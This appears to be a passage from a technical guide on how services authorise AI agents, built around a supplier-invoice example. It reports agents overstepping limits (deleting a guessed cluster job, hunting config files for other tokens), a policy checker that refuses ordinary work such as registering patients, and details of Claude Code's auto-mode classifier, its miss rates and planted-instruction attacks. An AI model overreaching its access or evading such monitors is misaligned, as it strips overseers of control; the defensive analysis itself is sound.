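**An unknown agent in the middle of the chain.** Suppose Maya's agent asks a freight auditor's agent to investigate the missing bearings. The auditor's agent passes the question to Alder's records agent, which calls Birch. Birch can identify Maya and the records agent but has no record of the auditor, and its answer may pass back through the auditor's agent. Otsuka and colleagues find that no deployed standard verifies a chain of several handovers, so Birch cannot confirm that the auditor took part. Recognising the calling software does not help, since Parecki and colleagues warn that a client's identity is no substitute for an actor's.

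Many lookup functions return the same empty value in most of these cases, so the rest of the program can't respond differently to each. Birch's function should return a distinct result for each case.

### Possible responses

Birch can *refuse* the call. Refusal is the right response to an unknown issuer and the easiest to build and test. The error message should stay general, because a message such as "Maya has no account" would let an outsider find out who Birch's customers are. Birch can log the exact reason. Similarly, Parecki and colleagues say that a server must not use its public list of supported grant types to reveal which issuers it trusts, but it may let an authenticated client ask whether it would accept a grant from a particular issuer. Maya's agent could ask this before starting the job.

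Birch can treat the caller as *anonymous*, with only the rights it gives the general public. Those rights are enough for reading a product catalogue. But all anonymous callers share one identity, so a permission that Birch adds for one of them goes to all of them.

If Birch trusts the issuer, it can create an account immediately. The agent can then continue without waiting for anyone, but Birch has to decide which permissions to give someone it has never dealt with.

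Birch can *ask Maya to link her accounts* by signing in through Alder and then signing in to her existing Birch account. This is strong evidence of a match because she proves that she controls both. However, she has to be available and must do it herself. If her agent could complete the link, a planted instruction might connect her identity to an account that an attacker controls.

*Holding the call for review* is suitable when records conflict, such as when two accounts share one identifier, because a Birch employee can investigate. Reviews take staff time, and an attacker could fill the queue with requests that have no chance of approval. Birch should therefore offer review only to callers from issuers it trusts.

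The remaining option is to *fall back on the agent's own account*. This can give a stranger more access than a known customer would get, but it is tempting because the agent always has an account, so the call goes through.

### How a stranger gets more access than Maya

Birch's own agent can read the shipping records of every customer. When it works for Maya, the intersection rule limits it to records that she may also read. A programmer might write the rule like this:

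```python
allowed = agent.permissions
user = find_account(token)

if user is not None:
    allowed = allowed & user.permissions
```

The `&` operator takes the intersection of two sets. If the lookup finds no matching local identity, the program skips the intersection and the agent keeps all its permissions.

| Caller | Calculation | Shipping records available |
|---|---|---|
| Maya, matched to C-3318 | Agent's permissions ∩ Maya's permissions | Alder's |
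| A stranger with no match | Agent's permissions | Every customer's |
| A stranger, with the rule applied correctly | Agent's permissions ∩ ∅ | None |

Leaving a permission set out of an intersection has the same effect as including a set that contains every permission. Because an intersection can never be larger than either of its parts, this code gives an unmatched caller at least as much access as a matched one. A customer could see other customers' shipments by sending a token that Birch cannot match.

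The stock-count agent can still use its own account, which Birch should register in advance with only the permissions needed for counting stock. If the lookup fails for a call made on a person's behalf, the call should never run under the agent's own account instead.

### "Nobody" in Linux and NFS

Operating systems had the same problem long before AI agents. Linux identifies each user by a number. A *user namespace* gives a group of programs, such as those in a container, its own user numbers and a table that matches them to the numbers outside. A user can be number 1000 outside the namespace and number 0, the administrator, inside it.

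Some outside users have no entry in the table. The Linux manual page *user_namespaces(7)* explains that when a program inside the namespace asks for such a user's number, it normally receives 65534. Kerrisk (2023) notes in *Linux Capabilities and Namespaces* that Linux's developers chose this number to match the "nobody" user in NFS, an older system for sharing files between machines.

In a user namespace, 65534 is only a display label for unmapped users. When an ordinary program opens a file, Linux in effect translates the program's and the file's user numbers back to the outermost namespace and compares those. Two unmapped owners therefore look the same from inside the namespace, but Linux still distinguishes them in permission checks. Birch could likewise display every unmatched caller as "unknown" while keeping each caller's issuer and subject for its decisions and logs.

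Linux also prevents a missing match from adding authority. An administrator inside a namespace can normally override file permissions, but most of these overrides work only if the file's owner and group both have mappings. Linux applies a similar rule to *set-user-ID* programs, which normally run with the authority of the file's owner instead of the user who starts them. If the owner or group has no mapping, the program still runs, but only with that user's existing authority.

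The developers did have to close one gap. Linux file permissions can give members of a group less access than everyone else, so a program could gain access to a file by leaving the group. This became a concern when user namespaces let ordinary users leave groups, which only privileged programs could do before. Linux 3.19 added a setting to block it. Any rule that gives a known group less access than unknown users gives the group's members a reason to hide their membership.

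According to the manual page *exports(5)*, an NFS server bases its access decisions on the user and group numbers in each request. An administrator on any connected machine has user number 0, the same number as the server's own administrator. By default, the server therefore treats requests from user 0 as coming from the anonymous "nobody" account. It does not do this for other sensitive users and groups, such as the user "bin" or the group "staff".

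NFS accepts ordinary user numbers without verifying them. Red Hat's *File permissions on exported file systems* warns that if two people on different machines have the same number, each can modify the other's files. A false match here does more harm than no match, because the server cannot detect the error.

An NFS administrator can also assign every caller to one account. In the manual's sample configuration, every machine has read-only access to a public directory as "nobody". Another line assigns every request from one PC to user 150, supposedly Joe, and allows writing to Joe's home directory. This is convenient if only Joe uses the PC, but anyone else who uses it gets his access to those files.

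### The anonymous user in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, treats invalid credentials differently from missing ones. Its documentation says that when anonymous access is enabled, a request with an invalid token receives a 401 error, while a request with no token proceeds as an anonymous user. Birch should keep this distinction. If it silently treated requests with invalid tokens as anonymous, Alder might not notice that its agent's credentials had stopped working.

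In Kubernetes, the anonymous user is named `system:anonymous`. The two main built-in authorisation methods give this user no access without an explicit rule, and old rules that cover "all users" do not automatically include it. Kubernetes can also add a prefix to names from an outside sign-in service so that an outsider cannot use a name reserved for the system.

These defaults do not prevent an administrator from giving the anonymous user too many permissions. Kubernetes' *KEP-4633* (2024), a proposal to restrict anonymous access, cites a production system in which someone had given that user the full administrator role, so anyone who could reach the system could have taken it over. Many organisations couldn't switch anonymous access off, because equipment such as load balancers has to check, without signing in, whether the system is running.

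The proposal became a stable feature in Kubernetes 1.34. Administrators can now list the exact addresses that accept anonymous requests, and Google's and Amazon's services limit these requests to three health checks. At any other address, an anonymous request fails before Kubernetes considers the anonymous user's permissions, so a role granted to that user by mistake does no harm there. Birch could protect its catalogue the same way. To test the limit, it can temporarily let the anonymous user read invoices on a test system and confirm that a request without a token still fails.

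### Creating an account automatically

Parecki and colleagues allow a server to create an account from the trusted claims in an ID-JAG if local policy permits. This *just-in-time provisioning* helps when Maya is entitled to use Birch's portal but has never signed in. The server must still reject some requests. For example, if Birch identifies people by a SAML identifier, it must reject a grant that lacks one.

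The draft's definition also covers updating an existing account, which is riskier. If Birch chose the account by email address, a reassigned address could give Maya's agent a colleague's history and permissions. Birch should create a separate account under Maya's issuer, tenant and subject, and merge it with an old one only after she has signed in to both.

A new account should start with only the customer viewer role. Before creating it, Birch should check its record of deleted accounts. The database should enforce one account per identifier, because an agent can send several calls at once and each call might otherwise create its own account.

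A person who signs in for the first time sees that they now have an account, but an agent might open accounts with dozens of suppliers in an afternoon without anyone noticing. Birch should therefore notify Maya and Alder's administrators when an agent opens an account, and close the account if nobody uses it.

### Empty values that pass a check

Even if Birch chooses the right response, a small programming error can let an unmatched caller through. Suppose Birch has suspended its customer Rowan over unpaid bills:

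```python
blocked = {"rowan"}

if token.get("tenant") not in blocked:
    allow()
```

The program refuses a call if the token names Rowan. But if the token has no tenant field, `get` returns `None`, Python's marker for a missing value. `None` is not on the blocklist, so the program allows the call. An agent from Rowan could get in if it obtained a token without that field. Birch can fix this by listing the customers it accepts and refusing everyone else, including callers with no stated organisation.

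The next test looks stricter because it requires a match:

```python
if invoice.owner == find_account(token):
    return invoice
```

Suppose Birch imported some invoices from an older system without recording their owners. For these, `invoice.owner` is `None`. For a stranger, `find_account` also returns `None`. The two values are equal, so any stranger can read any invoice without an owner. A safe version checks for missing values before it compares anything:

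```python
account = find_account(token)

if account is None or invoice.owner is None:
    refuse()
elif invoice.owner == account:
    return invoice
else:
    refuse()
```

This bug can appear when a developer moves a check out of a database. In SQL, comparing two missing values gives neither true nor false, so a query with the same condition would return no invoice.

A list of permitted callers can also fail. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, has an optional phone-call extension that is supposed to admit only approved numbers. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22431* (2026) explains that the software converted a missing caller number to empty text, which passed the test. The test also compared only the ends of numbers, which makes this mistake easy because in most programming languages any text counts as ending with empty text.

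Anonymous callers could reach the agent under both of the extension's restrictive settings, "allowlist" and "pairing", according to GitLab's *GHSA-4rj2-gpmh-qq5x* (2026). OSV's *CVE-2026-28446* (2026) rates the severity at 9.8 out of 10. Its description covers only versions before 2026.2.1, but Positive Technologies lists 2026.2.1 as vulnerable too and 2026.2.2 as the first fixed version, so 2026.2.2 is the safer minimum.

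To find such faults, Birch can repeat each request with the identity field absent, then null, then empty, then filled with spaces. The tests should include records that have no owner. Every attempt to read a private record must fail.

A more general remedy is to treat missing data as an error and refuse any call whose check produces an error. A rule such as "not on the blocklist" then cannot allow a call just because the organisation is missing. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a permission checker for AI agents that works this way.

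### The cost of refusal: an unregistered patient

The tests of LeanGuard also show that one refusal can stop much of the work that follows. Sankar and colleagues ran five language models as agents in simulated workplaces in seven fields, including medicine. The agents had permission to read certain records but not to change anything. Registering a patient is a change, so LeanGuard refused it in every ordinary medical case. Most later calls then failed because the patient's record did not exist.

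Success on ordinary medical tasks fell from 45.9% without LeanGuard to 0.3% with it. Across all seven fields, the agents solved 1,918 ordinary cases without LeanGuard but failed them with it. In 992 of these, just over half, LeanGuard first intervened by refusing to register a patient.

The refusals also distorted the logs. LeanGuard stopped 36,511 calls in ordinary medical cases, more than twice as many as in the other six fields combined. It classified 14,293 of these as conflicts with the application's state, the category that includes calls for a missing patient. Sankar and colleagues therefore left medicine out of their analysis of why LeanGuard stopped calls, but kept it in the overall success rates.

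The agent lacked permission to create a patient record that its later steps needed. The patient was not a caller whose identity failed to match, but the same problem would arise if Birch refused to create an account for Maya. The tests do not show how much a narrow permission to register patients would have helped, because medical tasks that required other changes would still have failed. The success rate also fell in the six other fields, from 60.2% to 24.3%, mostly because the agents could not make changes there either.

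Sankar and colleagues also found ambiguous identities when they prepared the tests, and left out 11 telecom cases because the orders had no single known owner. Birch has to give the caller an answer even in such cases.

Birch can reduce the disruption by letting an agent check that Maya has a local account before the job begins. If the match fails later, Birch should link each resulting refusal in the log to the first one, so that its staff can correct one missing account instead of investigating hundreds of errors.

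### Choosing a response

The right response depends on why the match failed and how much harm a wrong guess about the caller could do. Birch's catalogue is public, so the caller's identity hardly matters for reading it. Identity matters more for an invoice, which contains Alder's business information, and for a credit note, which changes what Alder owes. The table applies this to calls from Maya's agent.

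| Why the match failed | Read the public catalogue | Read invoice B-2087 | Request a credit note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch does not trust Alder's sign-in service | Refuse the token. The agent may call again without one, as an anonymous user. | Refuse until the companies set up trust | Refuse until the companies set up trust |
| Maya has no linked account | Allow as anonymous | Ask Maya to link an existing account. If she has none, create a viewer account if Birch's policy allows it. | Hold until Alder confirms that Maya may request credit |
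| Maya's identifier leads to two accounts | Allow as anonymous | Ask Maya to sign in to the account she uses, and link only that one | Hold until Birch's staff correct the records |
| Birch deleted Maya's account | Allow as anonymous | Refuse unless an administrator restores her access | Refuse unless an administrator restores her access |
| Birch gave C-3318 to someone else | Allow as anonymous | Refuse, remove the old link and review earlier calls | Refuse, remove the old link and review earlier calls |
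| The token names the agent but no person | Allow as anonymous | Refuse, unless Birch has already given this agent a service account for reading Alder's invoices | Refuse until the agent presents a grant for Maya |
| An unknown agent is in the middle of the chain | Allow as anonymous | Refuse. Maya's agent can call Birch directly instead. | Refuse until Alder identifies the unknown agent and Birch accepts it |

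## Deciding whether to allow or refuse a call

Once Birch has matched Maya to an account and translated her role, the enforcement point still has to check the call. Her agent is allowed to query Birch about an invoice, but a query could go to the wrong address, concern the wrong invoice or reveal another supplier's prices.

### Grounds for refusal

| Ground | Example from Maya's task | What the check needs to know |
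|---|---|---|
| The destination is outside the named boundary | The agent tries to upload the invoice to a public file-conversion site | Which services Alder has listed as trusted |
| The delegation does not cover the operation | The agent tries to approve the payment, which Maya may do but did not delegate | Maya's permissions and the agent's grant |
| The agent guessed the target | The scanned invoice number is blurred, so the agent disputes the Birch invoice with the most similar number | Whether the number came from Maya, a trusted record or the model's guess |
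| The credential belongs to another task | The agent's token cannot open an archived order, so it uses one that Alder issued for the month-end accounts | Which task each credential serves |
| The data may not go to this recipient | The agent quotes a competitor's price in its query to Birch | Where the data came from and who may receive it |
| An irreversible step lacks exact approval | The agent accepts a credit note as final settlement, though Maya asked it only to resolve any discrepancies | What Maya approved, including the invoice and the amount |

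Agents make some of these mistakes without any attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives examples from an internal incident log. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. When a user said "cancel my job", the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. Another agent met an authentication error and searched configuration files for other tokens. Anthropic calls an agent *overeager* when it understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve.

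A guessed target is hard to detect because the wrong invoice number looks as valid as the right one, so the check has to trace where the number came from. A trusted directory, such as Alder's supplier list, can identify a recipient the user has already authorised. Zhou and Zhang point out that a retrieved document cannot authorise a new recipient.

The month-end token is also hard to catch because it names Maya and the correct service, and none of the usual token fields identifies the task. Alder could add a task number to each token, or keep the tokens at the gateway so that the agent never holds a spare one.

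### Written rules: LeanGuard

Alder can turn these grounds into rules that a program evaluates. LeanGuard, the checker whose refusal to register patients disrupted the medical tests, works this way. Sankar and colleagues write its policies in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. A policy has three kinds of rule:

- A *permit* places a call in an authorised class. LeanGuard refuses any call that satisfies no permit.
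- A *requirement* adds a condition that must also hold.
- A *forbid* rules out a call even if a permit covers it.

The admission formula combines them:

```
D(c) = allow  ⇔  ⋁ p(c)  ∧  ⋀ r(c)  ∧  ⋀ ¬f(c)  ∧  ErrorFree(c)
```

The call's context c consists of the tool and its arguments, facts from the application's records, and the history of earlier calls. LeanGuard allows the call only if at least one applicable permit p holds, every applicable requirement r holds, and no applicable forbid f holds. The last term makes LeanGuard refuse the call if the evaluation produces an error.

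Suppose Alder permits the agent to read Birch's invoices and accept credit notes from Birch. Before the agent accepts a credit note, it must read the delivery record for that order, and Maya must confirm that exact credit note. Alder also forbids any change to suppliers' bank details.

| Proposed call | Permit | Requirements | Forbid | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice B-2087 | Yes | Met | None | Allow |
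| Approve the payment | No | None apply | None | Refuse |
| Accept credit for 50 bearings before Maya confirms | Yes | Confirmation missing | None | Refuse |
| Accept the same credit after Maya confirms | Yes | Met | None | Allow |
| Change Birch's bank details | No | None apply | Applies | Refuse |

LeanGuard would refuse the change of bank details even without the forbid, because no permit covers it. The forbid matters if an administrator later adds a broad permit for editing supplier records.

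The requirement about the delivery record depends on earlier events. LeanGuard has three operators for such rules: *once* (a matching event happened earlier), *previous* (a property held at the last relevant event) and *since* (a condition has held continuously since some event). A policy can limit the history to one resource, so reading a different order would not satisfy Alder's requirement.

LeanGuard takes its facts from the application's records and its own log of events. Text in a tool's output never counts as evidence, so a note on the invoice saying that Maya has already approved the credit has no effect.

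In one of the two sets of tests, every effect of a call also needs a *grant* that matches it exactly. A grant for Maya's agent might contain the following:

```
principal:    Maya's agent
tenant:       Alder
resource:     invoice B-2087
operation:    accept credit
destination:  Birch's invoice tool
clearance:    business confidential
maximum:      50 bearings
valid:        today, 14:00 to 18:00
```

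Sankar and colleagues allow no wildcards in a grant, so this grant would not cover invoice B-2088. The user must also confirm sensitive changes. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to the action, its arguments, the current state of the records and the details the user saw. It accepts each confirmation only once, and in these tests only within ten minutes. If Birch reduced the credit to 45 bearings after Maya confirmed, the agent would have to ask her again.

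Sankar and colleagues proved that LeanGuard's program reaches the same decision as the policy's logical definition for every possible history. The proof does not show that the policy is good. If Alder forgot to require Maya's confirmation, LeanGuard would enforce the policy without that requirement. The guarantee also assumes that the records are accurate and that every consequential call passes through LeanGuard.

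### What enforcement stopped and what it cost

The first set of tests used τ²-bench, which simulates customer service at a shop, an airline and a telephone company. Five Qwen models each attempted 278 tasks. Without LeanGuard, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 runs, and with it they executed none.

The zero follows from the design, because LeanGuard only passes on calls that it admits. The effect on task success is more informative. Success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when LeanGuard only refused a call, and to 70.9% when it also explained the refusal. The drop to 70.9% is small enough to be due to chance.

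Sankar and colleagues also tested two other guards. Forbidden calls took effect in 2.0% of runs with no guard, 1.6% with ToolSafe and 2.6% with Progent. Neither guard's rate differed from the unguarded rate by a statistically significant amount. The comparison favours LeanGuard because LeanGuard's own rules define which calls count as forbidden.

A language model judged the runs against the benchmark's full plain-English policy. It still flagged 5.6% of runs with LeanGuard, compared with 9.7% of runs without it. An audit of flagged runs found some mistakes by the judge and some requirements missing from the Lean policy.

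The second set of tests used DTap, a benchmark of simulated workplaces that includes the medical tasks. A *direct* attack puts the harmful instruction in the user's request, while an *indirect* attack puts it in material the agent reads.

| DTap result, all five models | Without LeanGuard | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
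| Ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The read-only permissions that lowered the last figure also kept the agents from registering patients. In travel, finance and law, the agents completed no ordinary tasks.

In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely require changes and the agents already have the permissions they need, they completed 75.3% of those tasks with LeanGuard and 75.1% without it. The large drop in task completion elsewhere therefore came mostly from missing grants rather than from the checks. LeanGuard also reduced the success rate of direct attacks in telecom from 55.1% to 2.4%.

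The same restriction makes the protection look stronger than it would be in normal use. No direct attack succeeded in travel, finance or law, but the agent could not make any changes, including harmful ones. If Alder gave its agent enough authority to accept credit notes, some attacks might use that authority. Sankar and colleagues therefore treat the zero success rate as an upper limit on the protection LeanGuard offers.

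LeanGuard allowed no call that changed anything in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded. The harm was in the agent's reply, such as a wrong bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis. Similarly, a check on tool calls would not stop Maya's agent from telling her that all 500 bearings had arrived.

### Tracking where data came from

A rule that checks only a call's destination and operation can miss a competitor's price in an otherwise normal message to Birch. To catch it, the system has to track the price from the ledger to the message. Zhou and Zhang describe several systems that do this, including CaMeL, which separates planning a task from processing untrusted data. Its interpreter carries out the plan, records which values depend on which others, and checks the policy at each tool call.

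For Maya's task, the plan might be to read the invoice, find the matching order in the ledger, compare the quantities and ask Birch about any difference. The text of the invoice could supply an invoice number but could not add a step to the plan. The interpreter would then keep a record like this:

| Value | Source | May Birch receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice number B-2087 | Birch's invoice | Yes |
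| 450 bearings received | Alder's record of its order with Birch | Yes, to resolve a discrepancy |
| A competitor's price | Alder's order with the competitor | No |
| A message that uses all three | All three sources | No |

The restriction on the competitor's price also applies to the message because the message depends on that price. Rewording the message does not remove the restriction. Alder can therefore use a narrower rule than banning all attachments or blocking every call to Birch after the agent has read the ledger.

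Alder still has to permit some exceptions. The delivery record is internal, but Birch needs its figure of 450 to investigate. Releasing restricted data under a rule that allows it is called *declassification*. The invoice comes from outside Alder, but it has to determine which order the agent looks up. Letting less trusted data influence a protected decision is called *endorsement*.

Limiting the form of untrusted data does not make it safe to endorse. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a source that may answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft is approved for release. The answer contains almost no information, but it can determine whether confidential data leaves the organisation. Alder could let Birch's agent say whether a second shipment exists, but not whether Alder accepts the credit.

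Tracking works only if the labels are correct and every system preserves them. If Birch's tool combines several customers' records in one reply, Alder's interpreter can label the whole reply "from Birch" but cannot identify which customers' data it contains. A plan made before the agent reads the ledger also has to account for what the agent might find there.

### A model as judge: Claude Code's auto mode

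Some grounds for refusal are hard to write as rules because they depend on what the user meant. Claude Code's *auto mode* leaves this judgement to a *classifier*, a second model that decides whether to allow or block each call it reviews. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode by default when a person uses it in a terminal or in VS Code.

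The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except simple lookups) and the project's file of standing instructions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so they cannot lead it to approve a bad call. It also does not receive the results of tool calls, where planted instructions usually appear. If Alder used such a classifier, it would not receive the tiny grey text on the invoice. It would receive only Maya's request and a call that sends the order list to Birch, which she never asked for.

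Anthropic points out that if the user never named a particular job, the classifier in this design cannot distinguish a job number the agent found in a search from one it made up. The same would be true of invoice B-2087 if Maya had not mentioned the number. Anthropic accepts this drawback because the design resists planted instructions. In its tests, adding the agent's explanations and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest of these, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

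#### The trusted-environment list

The classifier also has to distinguish destinations inside the organisation from those outside it. Anthropic's configuration guide describes a list of trusted code repositories, storage locations, domains and services. By default, the list contains only the folder the agent is working in and the remote repositories already connected to that folder, and the classifier treats everything else as external. Alder would have to add its ledger and document store, and decide whether to add Birch's invoice tool.

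Administrators write the entries in ordinary English and can also record which audiences may receive data from a sensitive location. The classifier ignores entries stored in the project's own settings files, because otherwise whoever wrote a downloaded project could mark their own server as trusted. Alder should likewise never let a document that the agent reads add entries to the list.

#### The order of the rules

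Anthropic's documentation sets out what happens to a proposed call:

1. Claude Code applies any fixed rules that match. A rule can deny the call, allow it or ask the user.
2. It approves most lookups and most edits to files in the working folder without consulting the classifier.
3. It sends the remaining calls to the classifier.

The classifier then works through four kinds of instruction, written in prose:

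| Instruction | Effect | Possible example at Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Hard deny | Blocks the call whatever the user says | Sending other suppliers' prices to Birch |
| Soft deny | Blocks the call unless an exception or the user's clear intent permits it | Accepting a credit note |
| Allow | Makes an exception to a soft deny | Accepting a credit note that matches the ledger and covers no more than ten items |
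| Explicit intent | Overrides any remaining soft deny | Maya writes, "Accept Birch's credit note for 50 bearings on invoice B-2087." |

A general request does not count as explicit intent. In Anthropic's example, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise it to overwrite a project's shared history. Maya's request to resolve any discrepancies would not authorise a final settlement either.

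An employee can add an allow instruction that overrides the organisation's soft deny. Anthropic therefore advises administrators to use a fixed deny rule for anything that must never happen. Claude Code applies that rule before it runs the classifier, and employees cannot override it.

#### Two stages

The classifier first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, under instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block the call, it evaluates the same information again, reasoning step by step. Most calls pass the quick stage, so the slower one adds little overhead.

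Handovers between agents need extra checks. A helper agent receives the main agent's instructions as a user message, so any task can look as if the user authorised it. Suppose Maya's agent tells a helper to accept whatever credit Birch offers. To a classifier that received only the helper's conversation, this would look like clear consent from Maya. Claude Code therefore checks the task before the helper starts, while the classifier still has the user's original messages, and reviews the helper's actions when it finishes.

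### Error rates when dangerous calls are rare

Anthropic tested auto mode in March 2026 on three sets of calls. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless calls that the classifier blocks, and the *miss rate* is the share of dangerous calls that it allows.

| Stage | False positives, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
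| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous calls through. The miss rate for overeager actions is uncertain because the sample is small, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, but not to overwrite the shared history.

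The number of correct blocks also depends on how common dangerous calls are. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 calls are dangerous:

```
correct blocks  = 10 × 83%      ≈ 8
wrong blocks    = 9,990 × 0.4%  ≈ 40
share correct   = 8.3 / 48.3    ≈ 17%
```

About five out of six blocks would be mistakes, even though the classifier is right on more than 99% of calls. The quick stage alone would make about nine correct blocks and 849 wrong ones, so the second stage is worth a few extra misses.

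| Dangerous calls per 10,000 | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Missed | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 10 | 8 | 40 | 2 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 17 | 68% |

Nobody has published the true proportion of dangerous calls, and it probably varies between workplaces. Alder could still accept 40 wrong blocks if each one caused only a short delay and a dangerous call that got through could send confidential prices to a supplier.

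The number of calls a classifier blocks is weak evidence of how well it works. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a refusal, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one refusal, assuming the errors are independent. Gusto would have to examine the blocked calls to find out how many were dangerous.

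### Newer measurements

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports several newer tests. In the largest, 1,053 paid testers each received a request to approve a clearly dangerous command while working on coding tasks. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

This does not show that the classifier has improved since March, because the commands were different. The March sample came from real work and included cases where the user's consent was unclear, while the August commands were plainly dangerous. The testers also worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

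Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks designed to find its weaknesses. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those figures include attacks that Anthropic had studied while making the changes. On a separate set that Anthropic had never received, the new classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

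Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 planted-instruction attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks switched off. Because the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, the test shows little about how much the classifier added. Simon Willison, a software developer who worries more about planted instructions than about accidental damage, wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem.

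The August article doesn't report a new false-positive rate, which affects the calculation above more than the miss rate does. If the miss rate fell from 17% to 7%, correct blocks would rise only from about eight to nine, and the 40 wrong blocks would remain.

Independent results are less favourable. In April 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on tasks where the user's goal was clear but the permitted targets or the possible damage were not. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% across 128 scenarios. The study deliberately chose ambiguous cases and counted harmful changes that auto mode does not send to the classifier, so the figure is not an estimate for everyday work. The result does suggest that classifiers need the most help with vague requests such as Maya's.

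### Rules or a classifier?

Supporters of fixed rules want the same call to get the same decision every time. An administrator can read a rule, test it and know what it will block. A classifier may change its decision after a small change in wording, and an attacker may be able to try many wordings. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* treats isolation of the agent's environment, not the classifier, as the security boundary.

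Instructions in a conversation are also weaker than rules because they can be lost. If Maya tells her agent not to accept any credit today, a classifier like Claude Code's would treat this as a reason to block the call. But Anthropic warns that the software may drop the instruction when it shortens a long conversation to save space. A fixed deny rule is stored separately, so it remains in force.

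Rules can't express much of what people want, which is the case against relying on them alone. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security instructions that developers had written for Claude Code and estimated that its built-in permission patterns could enforce 16.6% of them. Human reviewers' labels suggest the true share is lower. For example, "never commit secrets" concerns a file's content, but the patterns match only things like commands, file paths and web domains.

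That estimate applies to fairly simple patterns. LeanGuard's rules cover more of Alder's needs because they can also use account records, earlier calls and confirmations, but someone must still describe in advance what each tool does. In the DTap tests, LeanGuard refused 5,792 calls because it could not determine their effects. These included general shell commands, which can do almost anything. A classifier can estimate the effect of an unfamiliar command, but the estimate may be wrong.

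Rules do not remove the problem of determining what a user intended either. LeanGuard can check that Maya confirmed a credit note for 50 bearings because she did so on a trusted screen, which produced a precise record. Its proof does not cover turning an ordinary conversation into such a record. To rely on rules for an important decision, Alder has to ask Maya a precise question instead of interpreting what she said earlier.

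The disagreement is therefore partly about which decisions are worth that effort. Confirming every lookup would be tedious for Maya, but confirming a final settlement would take her seconds. Some companies already divide the work this way. Vorwerck describes how engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use fixed rules to deny the most dangerous commands and let auto mode judge the rest. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Gusto sends its MCP traffic through a proxy that limits the agent's permissions before the classifier reviews a call.

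Alder could use fixed rules for the destination, the delegation, the credential and the exact approval, because it can record all four as structured data. Data-flow rules would cover the competitor's prices. A classifier could look for guessed targets and for calls that have little to do with Maya's request. The classifier should be able to block a call that the rules allow, but never to allow one that they refuse. When Maya's agent tries to accept the credit note, the rules would require her confirmation for 50 bearings on invoice B-2087. Even after she confirms, the classifier can still block the call if the agent has added an agreement to buy another 500.

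## When a service refuses an agent that its user has authorised

Suppose Birch has not opened its invoice tool to outside agents. Maya can read invoice B-2087 in Birch's customer portal, so her agent opens the portal in a web browser and signs in with her password. The password is correct, and her account's role covers the invoice. But Birch allows only people to use the portal, and its staff block the agent when they notice it.

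Maya may read the invoice and has authorised the agent to read it for her. Birch owns the system and has authorised Maya, but not her software. Because Birch controls the enforcement point, it can refuse the agent whenever it can distinguish the agent from Maya. People dispute whether a service should be free to refuse a tool its customer has chosen, and whether the agent may pose as the customer to gain access. Amazon has fought over both questions with two makers of shopping agents, Meta and Perplexity.

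### Amazon's rule and Meta's Muse

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) require an agent to include "Agent/[agent name]" in the *user agent string* of every request, a line of text that normally gives a browser's type and version. The agent must not imitate human typing, solve puzzles meant to keep computers out, or get around a block. If the site asks whether the agent is a computer, the agent must answer truthfully.

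Following these rules does not give an agent a right to access Amazon. Amazon may limit any agent at its sole discretion, and an agent must stay away if Amazon asks it to. Complying also makes an agent easier to block.

The rule was more than a year old when Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can browse websites, fill in forms and buy things. Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September 2026. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove its site from Muse. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta declined.

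Amazon complained mainly that Meta never told it Muse would use the shop, that Muse does not identify itself, and that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which takes orders for restaurants and should respect their decisions about whether to take part.

Meta did not answer reporters' questions about the block, but *Introducing Muse* (2026), which it had published at the launch, explains that passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. Muse runs on its own virtual machine in the cloud. A second agent on that machine, Sentinel, must approve everything Muse sends to the internet, and asks the user for permission when needed.

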